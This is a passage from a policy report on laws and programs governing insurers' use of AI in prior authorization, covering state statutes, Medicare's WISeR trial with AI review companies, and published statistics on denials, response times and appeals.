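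By August 2026 at least 13 states had enacted laws on AI in medical necessity decisions. Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas had done so before 2026. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Minnesota, Utah and Washington followed in 2026. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027.

Published lists differ. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) also names 13 states, but it includes Connecticut and omits Minnesota, whose law appears in Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). Connecticut's inclusion is doubtful. In September, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reported that the state had announced rules for its own employees' plans and that its comptroller wanted legislators to enact similar rules for all state-regulated plans. Some lists also include Indiana, which restricts the use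 of AI to "downcode" claims (pay them under a cheaper billing code).

Regulators can act without a new statute. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association. The bulletin tells insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, and that regulators may ask how a system works and how the insurer tested it.

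State laws largely do not apply to self-funded plans because ERISA overrides any state law that "relates to" an employee benefit plan. ERISA exempts state insurance laws from this rule but forbids states from treating a self-funded plan as an insurer.

### The federal effort to override state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge burdensome state AI laws and the Commerce Department to evaluate such laws by March 11, 2026. According to Manatt Health, the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation as of late July.

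The Justice Department had acted once by then, in April 2026, when it supported a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general law on AI discrimination. A federal court paused enforcement, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that exempts most organizations covered by HIPAA, which include health insurers. The state's separate law on insurers' use of AI still takes effect in January.

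An executive order probably cannot override a state law. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, explains in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that this power generally belongs to Congress, which has twice considered barring states from regulating AI and declined both times. The administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general consumer protections.

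The effect of any such law on prior authorization would depend on its wording. A bipartisan draft released in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws on developing AI models but not laws on using them, so state limits on insurers' use of AI would survive. The National Health Law Program warns in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that the executive order could still weaken protections by pushing cautious states toward rules that insurers can evade more easily.

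### Decisions that the laws leave to software

Iowa and Georgia expressly let insurers use AI to help review requests. Some states and Medicaid plans already approve requests without human review, and MACPAC suggests that CMS confirm that software may do this. But an insurer could comply with a law requiring a clinician to make every denial and still raise its threshold for automated approval, which would probably increase denials overall.

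Many of the laws also cover only judgments of medical necessity. One state told MACPAC that its Medicaid system automatically denies incomplete requests and prompts the provider to resubmit. If an insurer did this when the back-pain patient's therapy notes were missing, she could receive a denial that no person had seen. Her doctor might correct the request within a day or not notice the denial for a week.

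The definitions in state laws create another gap. MACPAC reports that California, Illinois and Texas cover programs that apply fixed rules as well as AI, while Arizona and Nebraska cover only AI. A simple code-matching program such as PxDx might therefore fall outside the narrower laws. Some people MACPAC interviewed worried that broad definitions would overregulate basic tools. Advocates for patients and providers preferred broad definitions because simple rules can also cause wrongful denials. The UMR case supports their view, since denying every claim for a drug test doesn't require AI.

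### What counts as review?

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state laws he has seen require a person to sign off on the software's decision but don't specify what that involves. He said the laws offer no clear way to judge how much review is enough, and that people tend over time to approve whatever a computer suggests.

A few of the newer laws are more specific. In Washington, the reviewer must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Utah requires independent medical judgment and forbids the reviewer to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, which would include a computer's. Georgia prohibits AI from superseding the judgment of the clinician who takes part in the review. These requirements make it harder to defend a decision that the reviewer merely signed,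 but they do not set a minimum time for reading the file.

The reviewer needs enough time to find what the software missed, such as the sentence in the back-pain patient's notes about seven weeks of therapy. A reviewer who sees only the software's report has no reason to disagree with it.

Suppose software recommends denying 200 requests, of which 30 deserve approval. The numbers here are invented, but they show how much the quality of review could matter:

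| | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total time | About 33 hours | About 3 hours |
| Mistakes corrected | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Patients wrongly denied | 6 | 27 |

Either insurer could truthfully report that a clinician had reviewed every denial. A regulator would need other records to tell them apart, such as how long each file was open and which documents the reviewer read.

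### How well do people review software's recommendations?

MACPAC, citing research by Mello and colleagues, says that no study has compared health insurers' denial rates, or rates of wrongful denial, with and without automation. It also warns that human reviewers may not read requests thoroughly, or that the way software presents a case may bias them toward agreeing with the software.

The closest evidence comes from the experiment on physicians' reliance on language models and from UnitedHealthcare's internal test, in which denials rose. Neither shows how often insurance reviewers wrongly accept a recommendation to deny care.

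Medicare Advantage insurers already had to have a health professional review medical necessity denials in 2019 and 2024, but the inspector general (OIG) found many doubtful denials in both years. OIG's figures do not separate out the cases in which reviewers used software.

New state reports will help to fill this gap. Maryland now requires insurers to report every quarter how many adverse decisions they issued and whether they used AI or other software in making them. Washington's figures will also test a claim common among insurers, which Cigna's chief executive made to Congress in early 2026, that AI is "never used for a denial". However, a report on denials that AI "aided" could include cases in which software summarized the records and a doctor made the decision.

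If reviewers overrule the software in only 1% of cases, regulators can't tell from that figure alone whether the software is very accurate or the reviewers are inattentive. An insurer could find out by having other clinicians decide a random sample of the same requests without seeing the software's recommendations. If they approved many requests that the first reviewers had denied, the insurer would know that human review was failing as a safeguard.

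### Should the law require more?

The main argument for stricter rules is that a signature does little for the patient if the reviewer has not considered the case. The American Medical Association supports state rules that require insurers using AI to be more accountable and transparent. Legislators could build on Washington's law by requiring insurers to keep evidence that reviewers read the relevant records, and to test a sample of the reviewers' decisions.

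Insurers object to the cost of complying with many different state rules. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that regulation takes time away from making sure patients get the right care. AHIP wants a consistent national approach. One Medicaid plan told MACPAC that regulation could limit innovations that shorten approval times, and that plans may struggle to meet their deadlines without better automation.

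More review could also make patients wait longer if insurers did not hire more clinicians, though stricter review of denials alone would not slow down automated approvals. Human review is a useful safeguard only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. One person MACPAC interviewed thought AI might eventually make faster and more accurate decisions than clinicians. If it did, a rule that made reviewers second-guess every recommendation could lead to more wrongful denials. But insurers have not published the comparisons that would show whether their software has reached that point.

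Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, proposes regulating the software itself. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes her plan for states to require testing before a company may sell a coverage algorithm and monitoring while insurers use it. The plan is modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of high-risk medical devices. New state offices staffed with data scientists and health researchers would enforce the rules, and patients could sue. Oliva responds to the objection that this would discourage innovation by arguing that driving a clinically unsound algorithm off the market would be a success.

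Testing the software could catch a systematic error before it affected thousands of patients, while a reviewer who sees one case at a time might never detect it. But testing would not ensure that a reviewer read the unusual case the software got wrong, so states could reasonably require both testing and human review.

Oliva's approach might also reach self-funded plans. It would place duties on software companies rather than employers' plans, so a state could argue that ERISA does not override those duties, just as it does not override ordinary product safety laws. Oliva acknowledges that courts might disagree, but says the rules would still apply to other coverage, including Medicare Advantage. Their application to Medicare Advantage is uncertain, because federal standards override most state law there too.

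## What happened when Medicare hired AI companies to review requests?

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, but since January 2026 private technology companies have reviewed requests for certain procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS calls this trial the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model and plans to run it until the end of 2031. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they turn requests down.

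The 2024 rule makes insurers exchange requests by computer but leaves their review alone. The WISeR trial does nearly the reverse, because CMS invited companies to use AI in the review while doctors can still send requests by fax or mail.

CMS explained its reasons for the model in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). It cited an estimate that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion in 2022 on care with little or no benefit, and it pointed to its own earlier use of prior authorization. After CMS began requiring approval for five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. A study of a similar requirement for routine ambulance trips found no increase in emergency care, hospitalizations or deaths.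 These results support prior authorization in general but provide little evidence about using AI to review requests.

### Services and companies

The trial covers 13 services, according to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). They include steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of the neck vertebrae and arthroscopic surgery for arthritic knees. Skin substitutes for chronic wounds are included only in states where a local Medicare coverage rule applies to them. If the back-pain patient had traditional Medicare in Ohio, she could get her MRI without approval, but a steroid injection for the same pain would be subject to review.

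CMS looked for non-emergency services that already have published coverage rules and seem vulnerable to waste or fraud. It also chose some because software could approve them with less manual review.

Each state has one company: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

### Asking first, or treating first

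Doctors do not have to ask for approval in advance. If they do, the company should normally answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). An approval lasts 120 days. After a refusal, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation", the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.

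A doctor who doesn't request approval first can treat the patient immediately but risks not being paid. Medicare's regional contractor holds the bill and sends it to the AI company that would have reviewed the request. The doctor has 45 days to supply medical records, and the company should decide within three days of receiving them. If no records arrive, the contractor denies the claim.

Nobody can appeal an advance refusal directly. To appeal, the doctor must first provide the treatment, bill Medicare and receive a denial. Before treating, the doctor must also warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. Few patients are likely to accept an expensive implant on those terms. Most will depend on a resubmission, which goes back to the company that refused the first request.

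### What the software may decide

CMS lets the companies use AI, machine learning or fixed rules. Software may approve a request by itself, and CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible. A licensed clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The title of Williamson's *AI Now Decides if Texas Medicare Patients Receive Certain Types of Care* (2026) is therefore only half right, because software may not refuse care by itself.

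Like the state laws on AI denials, the guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review.

### How CMS pays the companies

The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews. WISeR companies instead receive a payment for each refusal that stands:

payment = average Medicare payment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average comes from the previous year's claims for that service in the area and excludes the patient's share of the cost. The discount accounts for money Medicare would have saved without the trial. It equals the percentage of such claims that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025.

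The quality multiplier depends on the percentage of available quality points a company earns. Companies receive full payment for a score of 85% or more, 95% of it for a score from 60% to 84%, and 90% for a lower score. The score reflects accuracy and timeliness, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. CMS checks accuracy by auditing whether decisions match Medicare's coverage rules. It originally planned to count surveys of doctors and patients too, and says it may add measures later.

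Here is an illustrative calculation for a service that costs Medicare $2,000, with a 3% discount:

| Quality score | Payment for one refusal |
|---|---|
| 85% or more | $485.00 |
| 60% to 84% | $460.75 |
| Below 60% | $436.50 |

The company earns nothing for an approval, so its payments for refusals have to cover the cost of every review. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests and spends $40 reviewing each, or $40,000 in total. At the full payment of $485 per refusal, it needs 83 refusals to cover its costs. If it correctly refuses 100 requests, it earns $48,500, for a profit of $8,500.

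Now suppose the company also refuses 50 patients who qualify. Doctors resubmit successfully for 20 of them, which costs the company another $800 in reviews, and the other 30 patients give up. Even if its quality score falls to the lowest band, the company earns $56,745 from 130 refusals and makes $15,945 after costs, nearly twice as much as before. These volumes and costs are invented, but the payment formula is real. The quality multiplier can reduce payments by at most 10%, so it is a weak deterrent by itself.

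CMS can impose stronger penalties by demanding a corrective plan, withholding all payments or removing a company from the trial. It also takes back the payment a company received for a refusal if the doctor or patient later wins an appeal.

CMS argues that two other features discourage wrongful refusals. The company gets only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it must pay for reviewing every resubmission. But these features discourage only the refusals that a doctor would contest, and a small practice with no staff to spare may contest fewer of them than a large hospital does.

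A company could apparently also earn money by refusing a request because a doctor's office never found a missing record. The guide lets companies refuse requests with technical errors or insufficient documents, and its conditions for payment do not exclude such refusals, although a request must contain certain basic data. CMS's shorter account mentions only requests that fail Medicare's coverage criteria, so the agency may not intend to pay for refusals over paperwork.

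An insurer has a larger stake in each denial than a WISeR company does, because it keeps all the money the care would have cost rather than up to a quarter of it. But an insurer, unlike a WISeR company, may have to pay later if an untreated patient gets worse.

### The first months

Some of the clearest evidence comes from CMS's letters to the companies. In March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records of the trial, and it has since published about 1,800 pages. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, a November Newsweek article by Hanson, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

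| Company | Problem CMS raised |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases had no decision letter, some after 23 days |
| Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to providers or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and CMS questioned patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | The online portal missed its January opening date and then an extended deadline in February |

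Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter, which had joined about a month after the others, blamed a rushed start and said the technical problems had not affected clinical review. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

Most of these are administrative failures, not AI failures. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* makes the same point about Arizona, where doctors with approvals from Zyter could not get paid because Medicare had not yet issued the tracking number required on the bill. RISE Health's *New report* says some practices had hundreds of thousands of dollars in delayed payments. The letter to Virtix, however, concerns which requests the company refused.

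Tahir describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who had driven two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal injection. On a trip in February, he learned that the injection now needed approval, so he had to make the drive again about a month later. His clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, and he didn't go.

In April, surveyed hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. This could happen even if the company met its three-day target, because each refusal and resubmission adds time. The survey covered 16 hospital locations in three systems, according to RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, released the results with the state's hospital association, whose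 members lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure.

EFF reaches harsher conclusions in Cohen (2026), *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. It says the records show widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. The records include complaints from providers, which are good evidence that a problem occurred but poor evidence of how often. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

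CMS has replied that doctors can skip prior authorization and that clinicians make every decision not to pay. Yaver (2026) points out in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating private insurers' promise to require fewer approvals. CMS has rejected a charge of inconsistency, saying that insurers are removing reviews that have become unnecessary while WISeR adds them only where waste is common.

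Doctors have complained of high initial denial rates, but the public evidence is mainly complaints, letters and small surveys rather than full counts of requests and approvals. The companies must report those counts to CMS, along with response times and reversals. In June, Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS asking for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

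Starting in July, the companies were to give gold cards to doctors who had submitted at least 10 requests and won approval for at least 90% of them. A company may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it.

### Attempts in Congress to stop the trial

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect.

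Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a resolution to repeal the trial, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking it up. The trial also met opposition in the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee, which in June approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left the trial running.

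The temporary law expires on December 11, so opponents could try to add a ban to the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

### What can the trial show about automated review?

WISeR companies have much less discretion than private insurers. CMS chooses the services and specifies the documents, and Medicare's coverage rules supply the criteria. The companies still decide how to read a patient's records and which requests software may approve without a clinician. For example, if a rule allows another spinal injection only when the last one brought substantial relief for three months, and the patient's chart says "much better until spring", the company has to decide whether that note meets the rule.

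The trial can therefore show how much decisions vary under the same written criteria. If one company refused far more requests than another for the same service under the same national rule, and their patients were similar, the difference would have to come from how they applied the rule. Doctors already complain of inconsistent interpretation.

CMS's audits could also provide an outside check on how often decisions made with AI are wrong, which private insurers have not published. CMS would need to sample both approvals and refusals, because an audit limited to refusals would miss mistaken approvals. It can use Medicare's claims records to see what happened to patients after a refusal, and plans to look for signs such as more surgery, new prescriptions for pain medication, hospitalizations and deaths. An independent evaluation will help CMS judge whether to expand the trial.

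The results will be hard to apply to other care. CMS picked elective procedures it suspected doctors of overusing, so even a high refusal rate could be justified, and software that handles knee arthroscopy well might do badly with admissions to rehabilitation hospitals. The letters cover only the first three months, when portals and mailing systems were failing, and later performance may be better.

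A more lasting limitation of the design is that CMS introduced prior authorization, AI and payment based on a share of the savings all at once in these six states. If spending falls compared with other states, any of the three could be responsible, and CMS's earlier programs suggest that prior authorization alone would reduce spending. To isolate the effect of AI, CMS would need another group of states where people reviewed the same services without AI, under the same payment formula.

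## What do the published figures show about denials, delays and appeals?

Private insurers now publish more about their decisions than the WISeR companies do. KFF collected the 2025 figures that 14 of these insurers posted, the first under the 2024 rule. Each insurer has at least 2.5% of its market, and together they cover about 71 million people.

| 2025 | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federally run marketplaces |
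|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Lowest and highest insurer | Elevance 5%, UnitedHealth 17% | L.A. Care 2%, Independence Health Group 23% | GuideWell 3%, Centene 25% |
| Expedited requests denied | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to answer a standard request | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |
| Median time to answer an expedited request | 0.4 days | 0.8 days | 1 day |
| Appealed denials overturned (standard requests) | 67% | 47% | 43% |

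Insurers approved most requests in every market and answered half of the standard ones within about a day. But insurers differed from one another much more than markets did. Denial rates can also vary within one company. UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 11% in Medicaid and 21% in marketplace plans. Patients in these markets differ in age, health and the care they need, so a higher denial rate does not necessarily mean the company is stricter in that market.

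### A baseline from before the new deadlines

All these decisions date from 2025, when Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans still had 14 days to answer a standard request and the APIs were not yet due. The figures are therefore a baseline for judging the new deadline and the APIs, but cannot show the effect of either. Insurers must post their 2026 figures by the end of March 2027, and figures for the first full year with the APIs should follow in March 2028.

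The median request was already answered well within the old limit, so the new limit mainly affects slow cases, which the median doesn't reflect. Suppose an insurer answers 60% of requests in one day and the other 40% in 12 days. Its median is one day, but its average is 5.4 days. Insurers must publish both numbers, and a large gap between them is a sign that some patients wait much longer than most. The share of requests answered on time would be more informative, but insurers don't have to publish it.

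Response times also leave out part of the patient's wait, because they are counted from when the doctor submits each request. Suppose the insurer denies the back-pain patient's MRI after one day because a therapy note is missing. Her doctor sends a new request a week later, and the insurer approves it the next day. The figures would include two one-day responses, although she waited nine days.

Denial rates could rise in 2026 even if insurers don't become stricter, because many have stopped requiring approval for services they nearly always approved. As with gold cards, this removes many approvals but few denials from the figures.

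### Denial rates and numbers of denials

An insurer that denies 6% of 200 requests and one that denies 15% of 80 requests each issue 12 denials. If they have the same number of members, a member of either plan is equally likely to be denied care, although the second insurer's denial rate is two and a half times the first's. Doctors also submit 120 fewer requests to the second insurer.

The new reports often lack the counts needed for this comparison, but Medicare Advantage insurers have reported counts to CMS separately since 2019. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the number of requests per enrollee and the share denied. Multiplying the two produces the last column here:

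| Medicare Advantage insurer, 2024 | Requests per 100 enrollees | Share denied | Denials per 100 enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 100 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 220 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 300 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 290 | 12.3% | 36 |

Denial rates alone don't show how many denials an insurer's members face, because the number of requests per enrollee also varies. UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, but the two companies issued almost the same number of denials per enrollee because Elevance received more requests. Centene's denial rate was about the same as UnitedHealth's, but it received many more requests per enrollee, so its members faced nearly three times as many denials.

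Medicare Advantage insurers received 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%. About a quarter of those denials were partial, as when an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions. The denial rate was 7.4% in 2022 and 6.4% in 2023. Because the rate moved by about a percentage point a year without a new deadline or API, a similar change in 2026 or 2027 would be weak evidence that the federal rules had an effect.

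The denial rates of 7.7% for 2024 and 12% for 2025 were calculated differently, so the increase does not show that denials rose by half. The 2024 rate is total denials divided by total requests. For 2025, KFF had to average insurers' rates weighted by membership, which gives more weight to companies with few requests and high denial rates. For example, if UnitedHealth and Elevance had equal membership, the 2025 method would give them an average denial rate of 8.5% for 2024, while dividing total denials by total requests would give about 6.4%. The 12% also covers only standard requests at six large insurers, whose 2025 rates KFF describes as similar to the ones it found before.

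Traditional Medicare is a more extreme case of a high denial rate with few denials. In fiscal year 2024, before WISeR began, it denied 22.9% of prior authorization requests. But it required approval for so few services that it received only about two requests per 100 beneficiaries. That is about one denial per 200 beneficiaries, compared with about 25 per 200 in Medicare Advantage.

### What insurers do not have to publish

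Insurers combine all medical services except drugs in a single set of percentages. UnitedHealth's 17% denial rate for Medicare Advantage in 2025, for example, covers services ranging from scans to hospital stays. An overall rate like this doesn't show that the company denied 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospital care in June 2024. A stroke patient choosing a plan would need the rehabilitation figure, while a healthy 66-year-old might care more about scans.

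Insurers also do not have to publish their reasons for denials. A high denial rate could result from strict clinical criteria, doctors who order doubtful care, or forms with missing pages. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) points out that the public cannot assess whether a denial was appropriate under the patient's coverage.

Without counts, even a zero is ambiguous. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

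CMS hoped that people would use the figures when they shop for insurance, but KFF's researchers had trouble finding some of them and could not find CVS's marketplace figures. Some marketplace insurers published one national average instead of figures for each state, and most insurers did not use CMS's optional template.

KFF's results for UnitedHealthcare show how hard the reports are to use. In April, KFF read the company's website as showing a 95% approval rate in Medicare Advantage. In August, it calculated that the company had denied 17% of standard requests. Insurers publish these figures separately for each Medicare contract, so the choice of contracts and the method of averaging may explain part of the gap. The August figure is closer to the 12.8% denial rate in the 2024 counts.

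### What a successful appeal means

An insurer may overturn a denial because its first reviewer made a mistake, or because the doctor has since sent a missing document. If the back-pain patient's insurer had her therapist's notes from the start and its reviewer overlooked the seven weeks of therapy, the denial was wrong. If her doctor's office forgot to attach the notes, the denial may have been reasonable given the file. Either case would count as one overturned denial, and she would have waited for her scan in both.

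Appealed denials are also a small and unusual group. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, or about 470,000, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000, which is 9% of all denials. If insurers had reversed the other denials at the same rate, they would have reversed about 3.3 million in total.

If every denial were reviewed again, probably between 9% and 81% would be overturned. Doctors have more reason to appeal when the treatment matters and the records strongly support it, so appealed denials are likely to be less justified than the rest. But some patients with good cases never appeal because they are too ill or do not know that they can. The inspector general's 13% figure for 2019 does not depend on who appeals, because it comes from a random sample of denials.

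The share of denials that are appealed varies between companies, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. In 2025, Kaiser reversed 40% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials and Centene reversed more than 90%. A low reversal rate can mean that the first decisions were sound, or that the insurer is reluctant to admit mistakes.

Medicare Advantage's overturn rate may be higher partly because of the program's automatic independent review. According to KFF, the inspector general's office has suggested that this review encourages insurers to examine appeals closely. Medicaid and marketplace insurers face less outside scrutiny, so their lower overturn rates are not evidence that their denials were more accurate.

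The overall rate for 2025, 67%, is not comparable with the 2024 rate of 80.7%. KFF weighted the 2025 average by enrollment. CMS has also told insurers to include external reviews in the 2025 figure, while the 2024 counts cover only appeals to the insurer.

### What doctors and patients report

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,000 practicing physicians from a range of specialties in December 2025. According to *Prior auth continues to crush physicians* (Becker's Physician Leadership, 2026), 93% said prior authorization at least sometimes delays care, and 82% said it at least sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment.

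These survey answers are compatible with a median response time of one day. If a practice sent 40 requests a week and got quick answers to all but two, its doctors could truthfully say that prior authorization sometimes delays care. The survey measures how many doctors have encountered a problem, and the share of patients affected could be much smaller.

The difference between counting people and counting requests affects patient surveys too, such as the KFF poll in which 24% of insured adults reported a delay within two years. Suppose an insurer delays 5% of requests and a patient needs four approvals in two years. If the delays are random, the chance of at least one is:

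1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19, or 19%

An insurer could therefore answer 95% of requests promptly and still delay care for nearly a fifth of such patients. The burden is greatest for people who need approvals often. KFF found that four in ten insured adults with a chronic condition call prior authorization their biggest health care burden apart from cost.

Many doctors also doubt that reviewers are qualified. Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026) reports that only 24% told the AMA that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently review denials based on medical necessity. When insurers offered a conversation with one of their own doctors, only 16% of respondents said that doctor was suitably qualified. Respondents probably know more about the second question, because they have spoken to the doctor. They may never learn who else reviewed a request, so their answers to the first question partly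 reflect how much they trust insurers.

The AMA surveyed doctors just before the first major deadline in the insurers' 2025 pledge, and a third expected the pledge to make a meaningful difference. Repeating the survey in late 2026 and 2027 would give a better idea of whether doctors' work had changed.

### AI-written requests and appeals

Doctors and patients can also use AI. A chatbot can draft an appeal from a denial letter and medical records within minutes, which could most help small practices and patients who would otherwise give up. Researchers gave high scores to the AI-written authorization letters described earlier, but they graded the letters against a scoring guide, and a high score does not guarantee that an insurer will approve the request.

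No public data seem to measure how AI-written requests or appeals affect insurers' decisions. Insurers do not have to report which submissions used AI, and many could not tell. In Medicare Advantage, 11.7% of denials were appealed in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so chatbots had not produced a visible surge in appeals by then. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the 2025 reports do not have to include the number of appeals.

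A company that sells an appeals tool may advertise how often its users win, but most Medicare Advantage appeals succeed anyway. Users who won 75% of such appeals would be slightly below the 2024 average, though they might have had harder cases. A fair test would randomly offer the tool to some patients with new denials and compare how many in each group eventually received the care.

If AI makes appeals easier, overturn rates could fall even as more patients benefit. Of every 1,000 denials today, patients appeal 115 and win 93, or 81%. With AI, they might appeal 300 and win 180. The drop to 60% would look like a setback, but almost twice as many patients would get their treatment approved.

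AI could also reduce denials by finding missing records before the doctor submits the request. But the approval rate would rise too if a model overstated patients' symptoms to fit the criteria and won approval for care they did not need.

### How to measure the effect of automation

Covered insurers don't have to publish the share of their decisions that software made. If an insurer's median response time falls from a day to an hour in 2027, the public figures won't show whether the APIs delivered complete records to reviewers sooner or the insurer let software approve more requests.

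To separate the effect of electronic submission from the effect of automated review, an insurer would have to record how each request arrived, whether software or a person decided it, and what the software recommended. It could then compare API requests with faxed requests among the cases that people reviewed. That comparison could still mislead if hospitals with better software also send more complete records.

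Comparing software's decisions with human reviewers' decisions is harder still, because staff get the doubtful cases. Software will therefore look faster and more generous even if it adds nothing. An insurer could correct for this by sending a random sample of the requests its software would have approved to reviewers who cannot see the software's answer. The results would show how much time the software saves and how often reviewers disagree with it.

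Some insurers will have working APIs in January 2027 and others will be late, so researchers could compare the two groups. If response times for the same service fell at the first group and stayed the same at the second, the APIs would be a likely cause. This comparison would need monthly figures for each service, but the 2024 rule requires only annual figures for all services together.

Researchers would also need to know whether the decisions were right. Faster answers are an improvement only if patients who qualify still get approved. Independent doctors could review random samples of approvals and denials from before and after an insurer adopted the software. Researchers should also count denials per member, because an insurer that automated its easy approvals might expand its list of services that need approval.

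### Changes to reporting

CMS updated its reporting template in July 2026 for the figures due in 2027. According to KFF, insurers must now post the figures on a page that visitors can reach through ordinary navigation. They must also report a median decision time of less than one day in hours, which some had rounded to "0 days". CMS now says it expects counts alongside the percentages, but it does not require them. The 2026 proposed rule would require counts and add figures for drugs, but would not require a breakdown by service.

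CMS has also started a pilot in which Medicare Advantage insurers can voluntarily report more detailed data, including results for particular types of service. CMS plans to make this reporting mandatory from the 2027 plan year. KFF expects the data to take several years to become available. In Medicaid managed care, states must now send CMS the number of requests each plan receives, and CMS posts those reports on its website.

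Massachusetts collected figures by type of service, including drugs, before it banned prior authorization for many services. The ban covers some in-network services with many requests and high approval rates, such as physical therapy and radiology for people with cancer.

A bill in Congress would reveal more about automation. The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act would apply to Medicare Advantage plans from 2029. The text that the House Ways and Means Committee adopted in July, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3514* (2026), would make each plan report:

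- the number and percentage of requests it approved and denied using AI, decision support software or similar technology, with a description of that technology;
- approvals, denials and appeal results for each service;
- average and median response times for each service, in hours.

CMS would publish this information for each plan. Federal agencies would also have to report by the end of 2030 on how letting software alone make routine decisions affects patients' access to care. The bill excludes drugs covered by Medicare Part D but includes drugs that a doctor administers, which the 2024 rule leaves out.

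The wording about technology is very broad. If a doctor denies a request after reading a software summary, the plan might have to count that denial together with those that software recommended. A plan that used some software in every review could report 100% for both approvals and denials, and readers would learn little from those figures. HHS could fix this by requiring separate figures for software that summarizes records, software that recommends an answer and software that decides.

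Plans would also exclude requests that lack the required documents when calculating response times, which creates the same loophole as in the insurers' 80% target. The bill partly addresses this by requiring plans to report how many requests they excluded.

The Wisconsin Hospital Association's *House Ways & Means Advances Seniors Timely Access to Care Act* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the bill passed the House unanimously in 2022 but stalled in the Senate after the Congressional Budget Office estimated its cost at $16 billion. The office estimated that a 2024 version would cost nothing extra because CMS had by then put parts of the bill into its own rules.

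The House Ways and Means Committee approved the current bill by 42 votes to 0, according to its *Full Committee Markup* (2026). The July amendment delayed the start by a year, according to LeadingAge's *House Committee Advances Bipartisan Bill to Streamline Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization* (2026). During the House debate on December 2, the committee's chair, Jason Smith, argued that publishing approval and denial figures would help patients and doctors compare plans (*House passes Riley-backed bill to speed up Medicare Advantage approvals*, 2026).

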